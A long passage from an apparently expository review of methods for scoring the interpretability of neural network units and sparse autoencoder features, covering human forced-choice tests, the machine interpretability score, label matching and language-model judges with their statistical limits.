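Testing more items with fewer judgements each can also fail when judges differ consistently from one another, because adding items does not average out a judge's personal bias. In general AI evaluation, where language models often act as judges, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that adding a third judge stabilised rankings more than doubling the number of test items did. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item ranged from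 9 to 100, depending on the dataset and on how the statistical model treated raters. A few raters with the same biases could similarly distort an interpretability score, though neither study concerns units in a network.

Three answers per unit are far too few to score a single unit, because the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. A unit with a true score of 80% would get 100% about half the time, and one with a true score of 60% would do so about a fifth of the time. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular feature as a warning sign of dangerous behaviour would need many more answers about that feature.

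The same is true of researchers who want to check an automated score unit by unit. If the true scores vary as they did in the 2023 pilot, an automated score that matched them perfectly would correlate at only about 0.5 with human scores based on three answers per unit. With 30 answers per unit, the correlation would be about 0.9.

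## Automated scores for image models

Researchers have found two ways to score units in image networks without running a new human experiment each time. They can compare a unit's activations with existing human labels for photographs, or run the forced-choice test with an image-comparison program in place of the human participant. The first method works only for properties that somebody has labelled. The second needs no labels, but it may share the weaknesses of the human test.

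### Matching units to labels

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the best-known early method based on labels. It uses photographs in which people have outlined and named objects, parts and materials. For each unit, the method finds the regions where activation is highest and measures their overlap with the regions given each label. A unit whose regions overlap enough with those labelled "dog" counts as a dog detector. A network counts as more interpretable when more of its units match a label.

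*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) used this method to study pruning, which deletes the connections that seem to matter least in a network. ResNet-50's interpretability did not fall until pruning was heavy enough to lower its accuracy too. Testing this with people would have required a new experiment for every pruned version of the network.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to SAE features. They trained SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 features on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2. Their labels come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of objects.

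For each attribute, they look for the feature that best matches the labels, treating a feature as simply on or off in each photograph. They measure the match with the F1-score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 80 photographs show a striped belly, and a feature is active in 50 photographs, 40 of which show a striped belly. The feature's precision is 80%, its recall is 50%, and its F1-score is about 0.62.

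An SAE may split one attribute between several features, so Klotz and colleagues also match attributes to small groups of features. They choose one feature, set aside the labelled photographs it accounts for, and choose the feature that best matches the rest, repeating this for up to three features in the main experiments. A group counts as on if any of its features is on. Groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did.

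This method would work if an SAE had one feature for striped bellies on small birds and another for striped bellies on large birds. It suits Klotz and colleagues' example less well, where one feature responds to stripes and the other to bellies. Identifying a striped belly would then require both features to be on, but the group also counts as on for a striped wing or a plain belly.

### Changing one attribute at a time

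A feature can match a label for the wrong reason. If most birds with striped bellies stand in grass, a feature that responds to grass will match the label "striped belly" quite well. To detect such mistakes, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one labelled property. For example, the model changed a bird's belly from plain to striped without changing the rest of the bird, its pose or the background. In the everyday scenes, the model only removed objects, because added objects would often have looked out of place. The final collections contain 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

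If the matches are right, this edit should switch on the group of features matched to "striped belly" and switch off the group matched to "plain belly". A group's change is 1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. TAPAScore is the average change for the added attributes minus the average change for the removed ones. If the added attribute's group switched on in 60% of pairs and the removed attribute's group switched off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score would be 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, because the scene edits add nothing.

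TAPAScore was near zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and clearly higher for trained SAEs. But SAEs that matched the labels well did not always respond correctly to the edits. For one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, larger versions matched the labels better, while TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size and conclude that the two measures largely agree. The bird results support that conclusion, but for everyday scenes the correlation between the measures was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features. Matching labels is therefore weak evidence of what a feature responds to unless an experiment confirms it.

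Making the image pairs still took a lot of human work. Four of the researchers checked edits by hand and rejected 36% of the scene pairs that an automatic filter had passed. They did not check every bird pair that had passed the filter, and in a blind check of 150 they rejected about 11%. Some of the errors in TAPAScore therefore come from the images rather than the SAEs.

The method's main limitation is that it can only match features to concepts that someone has labelled, a constraint Klotz and colleagues acknowledge. A person might easily recognise a feature that responds to blurred backgrounds, but CUB's attributes describe only birds. CUB has 312 attributes, and each can match at most three features, so at most 936 of an SAE's 4,096 features can have a match. With COCO's 80 kinds of objects, the limit is 240. The other features don't affect the score, whether they are clear or meaningless.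 The score shows how well an SAE represents a list of known properties, but it is weak evidence of whether a typical feature is interpretable.

### Replacing the participant

A program that compares images directly can score any unit, even without labels. Klindt and colleagues tried this in 2023 with LPIPS, a measure that uses the internal activations of an image network to estimate how similar two images look to people. Their program took trials from the comparison of nine networks and chose the query image that most resembled any of the nine strongly activating reference images, without using the weakly activating ones.

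For ResNet-50, the program's choices matched people's fairly well in early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (guessing gives 0.5). They matched poorly in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues focused the rest of their analysis on an early layer.

The program also chose correctly so often that its accuracy differed little between units. Klindt and colleagues therefore scored units with an interpretability index, the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most. The index is simple to compute but measures only whether those images look alike. Klotz and colleagues tested a similar measure that gives more weight to images that activate a feature more strongly. They found that it barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or from random activations.

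### The machine interpretability score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced the machine interpretability score (MIS) in 2024. It depends on how clearly the program favours the right answer as well as how often it is right. It uses a newer similarity measure, DreamSim, which turns each image into a list of numbers using several networks. DreamSim's designers adjusted those networks to fit people's judgements of which images look alike. DreamSim compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for more similar images.

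Each trial has a strongly activating query image *q*⁺, a weakly activating query image *q*⁻, and two sets of nine reference images, *E*⁺ and *E*⁻. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a query image and the images in a set. The program calculates how much more each query image resembles the strongly activating set than the weakly activating set:

Δ⁺ = *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)

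Δ⁻ = *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)

The program favours the right answer if Δ⁺ is larger than Δ⁻. It converts the difference into a probability of answering correctly,

*p* = σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). This function, the sigmoid, is 0.5 when *x* is zero and approaches 1 as *x* grows. The constant α determines how much a given difference raises the probability. A unit's MIS is the average of *p* over 20 trials with different images.

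Suppose a unit responds to stripes, and the query images are a striped cushion and a teapot.

| Query image | Similarity to strongly activating set | Similarity to weakly activating set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped cushion | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Teapot | 0.28 | 0.40 | −0.12 |

Here Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ is 0.37. Zimmermann and colleagues report choosing α = 0.16 so that the MIS would cover about the same range as human scores. The formula then gives σ(0.059), or about 0.51, which is hardly better than guessing.

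The printed formula can't have produced the reported results. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ can't exceed 4, and *p* can't exceed σ(0.64), or about 0.65. Yet the paper reports groups of units with an average MIS of 0.99. The researchers probably divided by 0.16 instead of multiplying. Dividing would give 0.91 in the example, and a difference of about 0.74 would be enough for 0.99. The appendix doesn't make clear which they did, and the same multiplication appears in the preprint, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, and in the 2024 workshop paper of the same title. Anyone who follows the printed formula will get scores close to 0.5, although units should still rank in nearly the same order.

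### Agreement with human scores

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human scores from 2023. The correlation was 0.80 across individual units and 0.98 across network averages. They had adjusted only one number, α, to fit the human scores, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the agreement.

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence for the score than it appears. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with LPIPS or DISTS, another older similarity measure, the correlations for whole networks were 0.98 and 0.99, but those for individual units were only about 0.5 and 0.7. A score can therefore match the network averages almost perfectly and still predict the results for individual units poorly. The human data also covered 14 experimental conditions, because the 2023 study had tested two of the nine networks in several settings. All nine networks scored about 80% on the standard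 version of the test, so if the 14 conditions included the harder versions, much of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty.

The researchers then used the MIS to predict the results of a new experiment. From the untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they chose the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each network. The highest group had an average MIS of 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The researchers gave 236 participants the usual forced-choice test. People did best on the units with the highest MIS and worst on those with the lowest, with the randomly chosen units from 2023 in between. All these differences were statistically significant.

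This is stronger evidence than the correlations with older data, because the researchers made their predictions before collecting the answers. The MIS and human scores had a correlation of 0.85 across the new units. The higher correlation doesn't mean that the MIS is more accurate than the 0.80 suggests, since units from opposite extremes are easier to tell apart than randomly chosen ones.

### The noise ceiling

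A correlation of 0.80 for individual units may be close to the highest that any proxy could reach on the 2023 data. Each unit's score is based on about 30 answers, so it contains random error that no proxy can predict. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 30 answers per unit 1,000 times and estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, at 0.82.

Their estimate of the ceiling is uncertain. According to the appendix, they simulated answers from the measured human scores and correlated the results with the MIS. This adds a second round of random error to scores that correlate with the MIS at 0.80, so the result should be below 0.80. The reported ceiling is higher, so it must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that used the MIS as the true probability of a correct answer. The spread of scores in the 2023 pilot implies a ceiling somewhat higher than the reported one, about 0.87.

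The difference between the noise ceilings affects how good the MIS appears to be. A proxy's measured correlation is roughly its correlation with people's true accuracy multiplied by the noise ceiling. The MIS has a measured correlation of 0.80, so its correlation with people's true accuracy would be about 0.98 with a ceiling of 0.82 (0.80 / 0.82) and about 0.92 with a ceiling of 0.87.

If the lower ceiling is right, researchers can't use the existing data to recognise a better proxy, because even a perfect one would reach a correlation of only 0.82, which is 0.02 above the MIS. With 767 units, the standard error of a correlation of 0.80 is about 0.013, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. With 120 answers per unit, the ceiling would rise to about 0.94 and the standard error would fall to about 0.006, small enough to detect a similar gap. At 16 cents per answer, the extra answers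 would cost about $11,000. Zimmermann and colleagues say that testing future improvements to the MIS may require more human data.

### Results for 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the MIS for 835 networks, whose averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest average, although it classifies only 69% of photographs correctly.

More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human study had found no such relationship, but it covered only nine networks, too few to reliably detect a correlation of this size. Colin and colleagues also found negative correlations of a similar size when people had to point to or describe features, though none was statistically significant.

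The networks differed mainly in their lowest-scoring units. In almost every network, units near the top of the range scored about 0.95. In the networks with the most variable scores, a separate group of units scored just above 0.5, which suggests that people would find them nearly impossible to predict.

The researchers also report that deeper and wider layers tend to be more interpretable. For the most common types of layer, they give correlations of 0.85 with depth and 0.94 with width, based on averages over large groups of layers. For individual layers, the correlations are only 0.38 and 0.26, so a layer's depth or width is a poor guide to its score.

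Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs of training (passes through the training photographs). The average MIS was above chance before training, rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, and then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to understand.

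The untrained network's score may be correct. Its units appear to depend strongly on colour, and a person could learn to predict that a unit will be more active for blue photographs than for brown ones. So a unit can be predictable even if the network has not learned to do anything useful with it.

*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) found something similar in networks damaged by pruning. Some still had a high MIS even though their accuracy was about 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 categories. In another study, which used Network Dissection, the interpretability of ResNet-50 declined once pruning reduced its accuracy. The results may differ because the studies pruned networks in different ways, but also because Network Dissection requires a unit to match a named concept, whereas the MIS can be high whenever a unit's images share some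 visual property.

### Elimination in the formula

The main objection to the MIS is that its creators validated it against a test that people can partly solve by elimination. Rearranging the formula shows that the program can do the same:

Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = [*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺)] + [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)].

The first bracket measures which query image looks more like the strongly activating set, and the second measures which looks more like the weakly activating set. The two brackets have equal weight, so a unit whose weakly activating images share a clear subject but whose strongly activating images have nothing in common can score as high as a unit with the opposite pattern.

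In the cushion and teapot example, the first bracket is 0.22 and the second is 0.15. If the strongly activating images gave no information, the first bracket would be zero, but the remaining 0.15, divided by 0.16, would still give a probability of 0.72.

In the control experiment by Colin and colleagues, the baselines people reached by elimination differed by 6.4 points between two networks. The average MIS for all 835 networks spans only about 11 points. If elimination affects the MIS by similar amounts, it could explain much of the ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report a version of the MIS with uninformative strongly activating images. This version would be easy to compute because it needs no participants.

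A high correlation with human scores doesn't answer the objection. If elimination raises people's scores for some units, a proxy that gains from elimination on the same units will correlate better with those scores. The program that Klindt and colleagues used in 2023 ignored the weakly activating images, so it couldn't use elimination. Its scores matched human scores less closely, but this doesn't show that elimination is needed, because LPIPS also performed poorly in the MIS formula.

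The problem would become more serious if researchers trained networks to have a high MIS. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested in 2023 that networks could be trained on an automated measure to make them more interpretable. The 2024 paper warns that such networks might score well but remain hard for people to understand. For instance, training might give each unit a recognisable set of weakly activating images, which would raise the MIS without making it clearer what activates the unit.

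### Sparse autoencoders

Zimmermann and colleagues report in their main text that SAE features and a network's original units showed no systematic difference in MIS. Their appendix results are more favourable to SAEs. In one layer of GoogLeNet, SAE features scored about the same as the original units, which already averaged 0.912. But in a layer of ResNet-50 where the original units averaged 0.854, SAEs with ten times as many features averaged between 0.892 and 0.922. The SAE with the most features active at once had the lowest average.

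The gain of four to seven points in ResNet-50 is similar to the human result in *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), where people did five to nine points better on dictionary directions than on neurons. That study used a different method to find its directions and drew units from many layers, so the match may be partly a coincidence. The GoogLeNet result may mean that an SAE can improve little on the original units when they already score highly.

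The MIS may also underestimate SAE features. A feature is inactive on most images, so thousands of photographs can tie for the lowest activation. The "weakly activating" images are then chosen arbitrarily and are unlikely to share a subject. A neuron can have negative activations, and its lowest-ranked photographs may share a subject, such as corn. Elimination would then raise the neuron's score but not the feature's. In the human study, the advantage of directions over neurons grew when the researchers made elimination harder, which weakly supports this idea, but the change was not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the MIS against people's answers only for a network's original units, so its accuracy for SAE features is unknown.

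The same problem could explain a result in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*. Units in a network's final layer had a consistently low MIS, although each represents a single category and should be easy to predict. These units output probabilities close to zero for most photographs, so their weakly activating images may also have little in common.

### Other automated judges

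*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes two further tests in which models such as DreamSim and LPIPS replace human participants. The first is an odd-one-out task that measures how consistent a unit's strongly activating inputs are. The second extends the task to a set of units and estimates how many distinct concepts they cover. The MIS does not measure this variety, so an SAE with a thousand copies of one clear feature would get an excellent average MIS. The conference abstract gives no results, so it is not yet evidence that either test agrees with human judgments.

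*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures clarity, similarity, the number of different meanings in a unit's examples, and redundancy in a set of concepts. Its user studies compared the first three measures, but not redundancy, with human perception.

Another option is to describe images in words and let a language model judge the descriptions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* did this for SAE features by captioning patches of images. With the same SAE, the average score rose from 0.20 to 0.33 when a language model with 4 billion parameters replaced one with 2 billion. Captions also lose visual detail, and many of the explanations used generic terms. A low score may therefore result from the captions or the language model, even if a person could easily recognise the features.

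Some language models can judge images without captions. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) asked four people, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite to rate synthetic images for 100 SAE features. Of the three methods used to make the images, the same one got the highest average rating from the people and from each model. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two models choosing at random would both pick the people's favourite one time in nine. The raters judged how clear the images were and did not predict activations.

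Researchers have begun to use the MIS beyond image networks. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies it to neurons recorded from the visual cortex and to units in three language models. For the language models, single words replace the photographs, and the word representations of GPT-2 small replace DreamSim. The paper presents this as a way to avoid circularity, but GPT-2 small is also one of the three models it tests. The evidence that the MIS predicts people's answers comes from photographs and DreamSim, so it does not show that a word-based version would too.

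## Language models as judges of language-model features

Researchers who study language models usually score features by having a second language model stand in for a human judge, and rarely by measuring how similar passages are. There is much less evidence that these judges agree with people than there is for the automated measures used with images. The most detailed comparison covers 56 features, while the 2023 image study collected human answers about 767 units.

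### Ratings by people

Early studies of SAE features in language models relied on people, but asked them for ratings instead of predictions. Bricken and colleagues, who described the Arabic-script feature, had a member of their own team rate features and neurons blind. Many neurons seem to have one meaning if the rater sees only the text that activates them most. The researchers therefore divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from all of them. The rater formed an interpretation of the unit and gave points for:

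- confidence in the interpretation (up to 3)
- how well the most active tokens fitted it (up to 5)
- how well the unit's effects on the model's output fitted it (up to 3)
- how specific the interpretation was (up to 3).

The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, which means the rater could not even form a hypothesis about a typical neuron.

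Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but its size depends on the judgement of one person who worked on the project. Blinding may not have helped much, because a unit that responds to citations, dialogue and Korean text is easy to recognise as a neuron. The points also partly reflect a feeling of understanding, which can be strong even when a person's predictions are poor.

A Gated SAE determines whether a feature is active separately from estimating how active it is. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested whether this made features easier to interpret. Five people rated 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters saw the features in random order without knowing which type of SAE each came from. For each feature, they wrote an explanation if they could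 find one, then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0. They compared Gated and ordinary features in 171 pairs, matched by model, position in the model and rater. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06). The researchers concluded that Gated features were at least comparable to ordinary ones, but not definitely better.

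The width of that interval suggests that the researchers would have needed about 400 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.13. Experts would then have had to inspect 800 features by hand to answer one question about one design. Each feature also had only one rater, so the study can't show how much experts agree about the same feature.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the work to GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, describe how the method scores a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL:

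1. The researchers run 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on each token.
2. GPT-4 reads the passages that activate the neuron most, together with the activations, and writes a short explanation.
3. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It sees the explanation and some new text, but no activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

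OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons with its announcement of the same title. More than 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers and in larger models.

An explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that no person could follow. The researchers checked for this by asking people to compare explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 and predicted activations more accurately.

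Bricken and colleagues used a similar method with Claude in place of GPT-4. For each unit, Claude made 540 predictions over 60 short passages, half from across the unit's activation range and half random. Claude predicted the activations of features better than those of neurons, in agreement with the human rater. But a judge can agree with people about the averages of two very different groups and still disagree about individual units, as happened with the older similarity measures for images.

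A poor explanation can also get a high simulation score. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is only "the word *stop*", the simulator will predict activity on every "stop", including the one in "bus stop". The score can still be high if the feature is active in most of the test passages that contain the word. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, treating each one as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that refers to a concept and on no other text. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates.

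### Detection and fuzzing

In simulation, a language model predicts activation values. Paulo and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, the model judges whether a passage activates the feature, which tests whether the explanation identifies the right kind of passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature, which tests whether the explanation identifies the right words.

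For each feature they used to compare these tests, Paulo and colleagues took 100 passages that activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not. These passages cover weak activations as well as strong ones, unlike the standard image test.

Inactive passages chosen at random do little to expose an explanation that is too broad. If one passage in 500 contains the word "stop", a random sample of 100 will usually contain none. A judge given the explanation "the word *stop*" will then label all the inactive passages correctly. Fuzzing has the same weakness if all its passages activate the feature, because the judge can use that explanation to pick out the right token in each of them. To catch the mistake, researchers would have to include inactive passages that contain the word, such as ones with "bus stop".

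The tests do not rank features in the same order. In a sample of 100 features, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing but only 0.38 for detection. Researchers also calculate the scores differently, so two papers can report different "detection scores" for identical answers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the AUC for both detection and fuzzing, while other studies use the F1-score or the share of correct answers.

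### The SAEBench score and a worked example

SAEBench, a 2025 collection of standard tests for SAEs, includes a form of detection that it calls automated interpretability. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 128 features from each of several SAEs. For each feature, one language model wrote an explanation from 15 active passages. Another model then received the explanation and 15 new passages, and listed the numbers of the passages where it predicted the feature would be active. The score is the share of the 15 predictions that are correct.

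Jin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a feature for round shapes. The passages that activate it most include the words "round" and "circular", used of bowls, craters, holes and windows. The explanation describes the feature as responding to words for round or circular shapes. Nine of the 15 new passages have nothing to do with the topic. They mention Facebook, financial traders and an American football team, for instance. These are the other six:

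| Passage | Relevant words | Prediction from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a circular bezel | Active |
| 8 | the circular structure of a crater | Active |
| 10 | the eleventh round of a sports competition | Inactive |
| 11 | flying discs that are circular | Active |
| 13 | a circular-grained finish | Active |
| 14 | two big round holes | Active |

Suppose the feature actually responds to the word "round" in any sense, and so is active in all six passages. A judge following the explanation lists passages 5, 8, 11, 13 and 14. This misses passage 10 but is right about the other 14, for a score of 93%. The F1-score is 0.91, because the judge's precision is 100% and its recall is five out of six.

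A judge who answered "none" would still score 60%, since nine of the passages are inactive, but would have an F1-score of 0.

The nine unrelated passages also make the test easy. A program that only searched for "round" and "circular" would get at least 14 of the 15 predictions right. The only difficult passage is the one about a sports competition, which uses "round" in another sense. A test with more passages like that would be much better at separating good explanations from rough ones.

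### Separating the feature from its explanation

The feature in the example follows a simple rule, so the mistake about passage 10 does not show that the feature is hard to understand. The model that wrote the explanation received only the 15 strongest cases, all about shapes, so it had no evidence of how the feature responds to other senses of "round". The score therefore depends on the explainer's skill as well as the feature's clarity.

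A feature's score can depend heavily on how it is explained. OpenAI found that average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and rose again when GPT-4 revised its explanations after considering possible counterexamples. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of revision on 250 SAE features in *From Input to Output*. In their test, a language model writes sentences that should activate the feature according to the explanation, and similar ones that should not. The test then checks both against the feature's real activations. The average score for the same features rose from 83.3% to 93.3% after a system revised the explanations over up to ten rounds. Some of that gain may come from fitting the explanations to the test, because the system uses the test results as feedback.

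Bias in explanation-based scores is a serious problem for comparing SAEs. An SAE whose features are easy to name will score higher than one whose features are easy to recognise but hard to describe. Using the same explainer and judge for both makes the comparison fairer but does not remove this bias. Explanation-based scores are better suited to deciding whether a particular explanation is good enough to use.

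### The intruder test

Paulo and Belrose's intruder test uses no explanation of the feature. In each trial, the judge is given five 32-token passages and has to pick the one that does not activate the feature. That passage, the intruder, activates some other feature.

The researchers mark the tokens that activate the feature in the four active passages. They also mark about as many random tokens in the intruder, so that the judge can't identify it by its lack of marks. In each trial, the four active passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, which varies between trials. A feature's score is the average accuracy over the whole range.

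The 56 features in the human comparison came from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves, judging most features in 10 to 20 trials. Their accuracy was 65% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least 50 trials per feature. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The table shows the ordinary correlation for several judges and for other automated tests of the same 56 features.

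| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Intruder test, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Intruder test, QwQ 32b | 0.78 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 70b | 0.77 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 8b | 0.64 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding score | 0.48 |

The example embedding score is a text version of the machine interpretability score (MIS) that takes little compute, because it measures the similarity of passages with a model of only 22 million parameters. The MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores for image units, so 0.48 is disappointing. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model represents the passage as a whole and gives too little weight to the marked tokens. If so, it would rate two passages about cooking as similar even if the feature responds only to the commas in one of them,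 and a similarity score that works for photographs may fail for text.

Detection also did poorly, although it is one of the most widely used tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because the people did the intruder test, not detection. A fairer study would have people do each task and compare the model with them on that task. But detection scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in people's intruder-test scores (0.50² = 0.25), so researchers have little reason to rely on them to judge whether a person could recognise a feature from examples.

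### How much the correlation of 0.85 shows

With only 56 features, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.91. Noise in the human scores also lowers the measured correlation. Those scores appear to have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so with 15 trials per feature, even a perfect proxy would correlate with them at only about 0.94. Claude's score is good by this standard, though it leaves more room for improvement than the MIS appears to.

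Paulo and Belrose also compared two people's scores on 40 features, with only three to five trials per feature. The correlation was 0.87, but chance errors should have limited it to about 0.7 if each person had judged different trials. The two people probably judged the same trials, so an unusually easy or misleading intruder affected both scores. If so, the correlation shows that they gave similar answers to the same questions, but not that three to five trials are enough to score a feature. Claude's scores on these features had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

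The main limitation is that the human judges were the researchers themselves. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly on photographs, but text features often depend on grammar, punctuation or programming syntax, which lay people may find harder to notice. The study therefore supports using Claude in place of an interpretability researcher, but provides little evidence about how well Claude agrees with anyone else.

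The marks on the tokens may also give judges a shortcut, because they fall on whatever activates the feature in the active passages but at random in the intruder. If four passages have marks on nouns and the fifth has them on "of" and half of a surname, a judge can pick the fifth without knowing which nouns the feature responds to. As with elimination in the image test, a high correlation between people and models would not expose this problem.

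### Why a stricter judge is welcome

People mostly scored higher than Claude on the same features. Paulo and Belrose call this "good news", because it suggests that Claude was not finding convoluted patterns that people could not. The score is meant to estimate what people can understand. If a judge misses some interpretable features, researchers will underestimate an SAE, but they will not think they understand something that they don't.

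Practice may also explain part of the human advantage over Claude. People saw each feature 10 to 20 times and could remember it from earlier trials, whereas Claude started every trial afresh. The researchers mixed the features to reduce this effect, but that many encounters are still enough to learn something.

Even if a language model scores lower than people on average, it could overestimate how interpretable some features are to people. It could miss many simple patterns and still detect a few that no person would notice. Researchers could check for this by listing the features on which the model did well and people did badly, and giving people more trials on those.

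The intruder test can also show how a feature's meaning changes with its activation. In a variation, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the activation range. If a feature had one meaning and was either on or off, a judge could only guess which passage was the odd one. Llama 3.1 70b found it 51% of the time when four passages had the strongest activations and one had the weakest. When four had the weakest and one had the strongest, it was right only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Perhaps the strongly active passage looked like the best example of the pattern, so the model chose one of the weaker ones. The result rules out that most of these features are on-off detectors with a single meaning. It also fits the image experiments, where people who had studied the strongest activations did badly on weaker ones.

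### Raw agreement and chance

Jin and colleagues recruited three people at a university to repeat the SAEBench procedure on 30 features. For each feature, each person studied the active passages, wrote an explanation and made 15 predictions, for a total of 450 per person. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini.

Raw agreement can be high even between judges who know nothing. Suppose that two people each answer "inactive" to 90% of passages, choosing at random. They will both say "inactive" 81% of the time and both say "active" 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of passages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

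κ = (*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*).

It is 0 when two judges agree no more than random answers would, and 1 when they agree every time.

Jin and colleagues report no kappa, but it can be roughly estimated. If people and GPT-5-mini each marked a third of the passages as active, as in the example about round shapes, the expected agreement would be about 56% and kappa would be 0.94. If they each marked a tenth, kappa would be 0.85. The agreement is therefore not just a product of many "inactive" answers. It was still a less demanding test of judgement, because most passages probably had nothing to do with the feature, and almost anyone would classify those correctly.

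The scores for individual features agreed less well. The correlation between a person's scores and the model's averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people. It can be this low despite 97.3% agreement because most features score close to the maximum. In the SAEs that supplied the 30 features, the average score was about 0.92, or 14 correct predictions out of 15. When scores are this close together, a single answer on which a person and the model differ can change a feature's rank considerably, but such differences barely affect an SAE's average.

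The average was also stable when Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5. Both judges ranked the five types of SAE in the same order, with one type clearly last at about 0.87 and the rest between 0.90 and 0.93. But the top two differed by only 0.003 with GPT-5-mini and 0.006 with GPT-5, and tests of 128 features per SAE can't establish such a small lead, whichever model is the judge. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also found that test settings can matter more than the SAE's design.

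### Other comparisons from 2026

*RouterInterp* (2026) gives both raw agreement and kappa. It studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Its explanations describe the text that each expert receives. Two people and a language model used these explanations to label 150 examples, six for each of 25 experts.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
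|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 81% | 0.49 |
| Person and model | 86% | 0.60 |

The two kappas imply that random answers would have agreed more than 60% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement between people was only moderate. The model agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other, but the difference was not statistically significant. The low agreement between people also limits what the study can show, because a model can't closely match both judges when they often disagree. With more raters, the majority view could have served as the standard.

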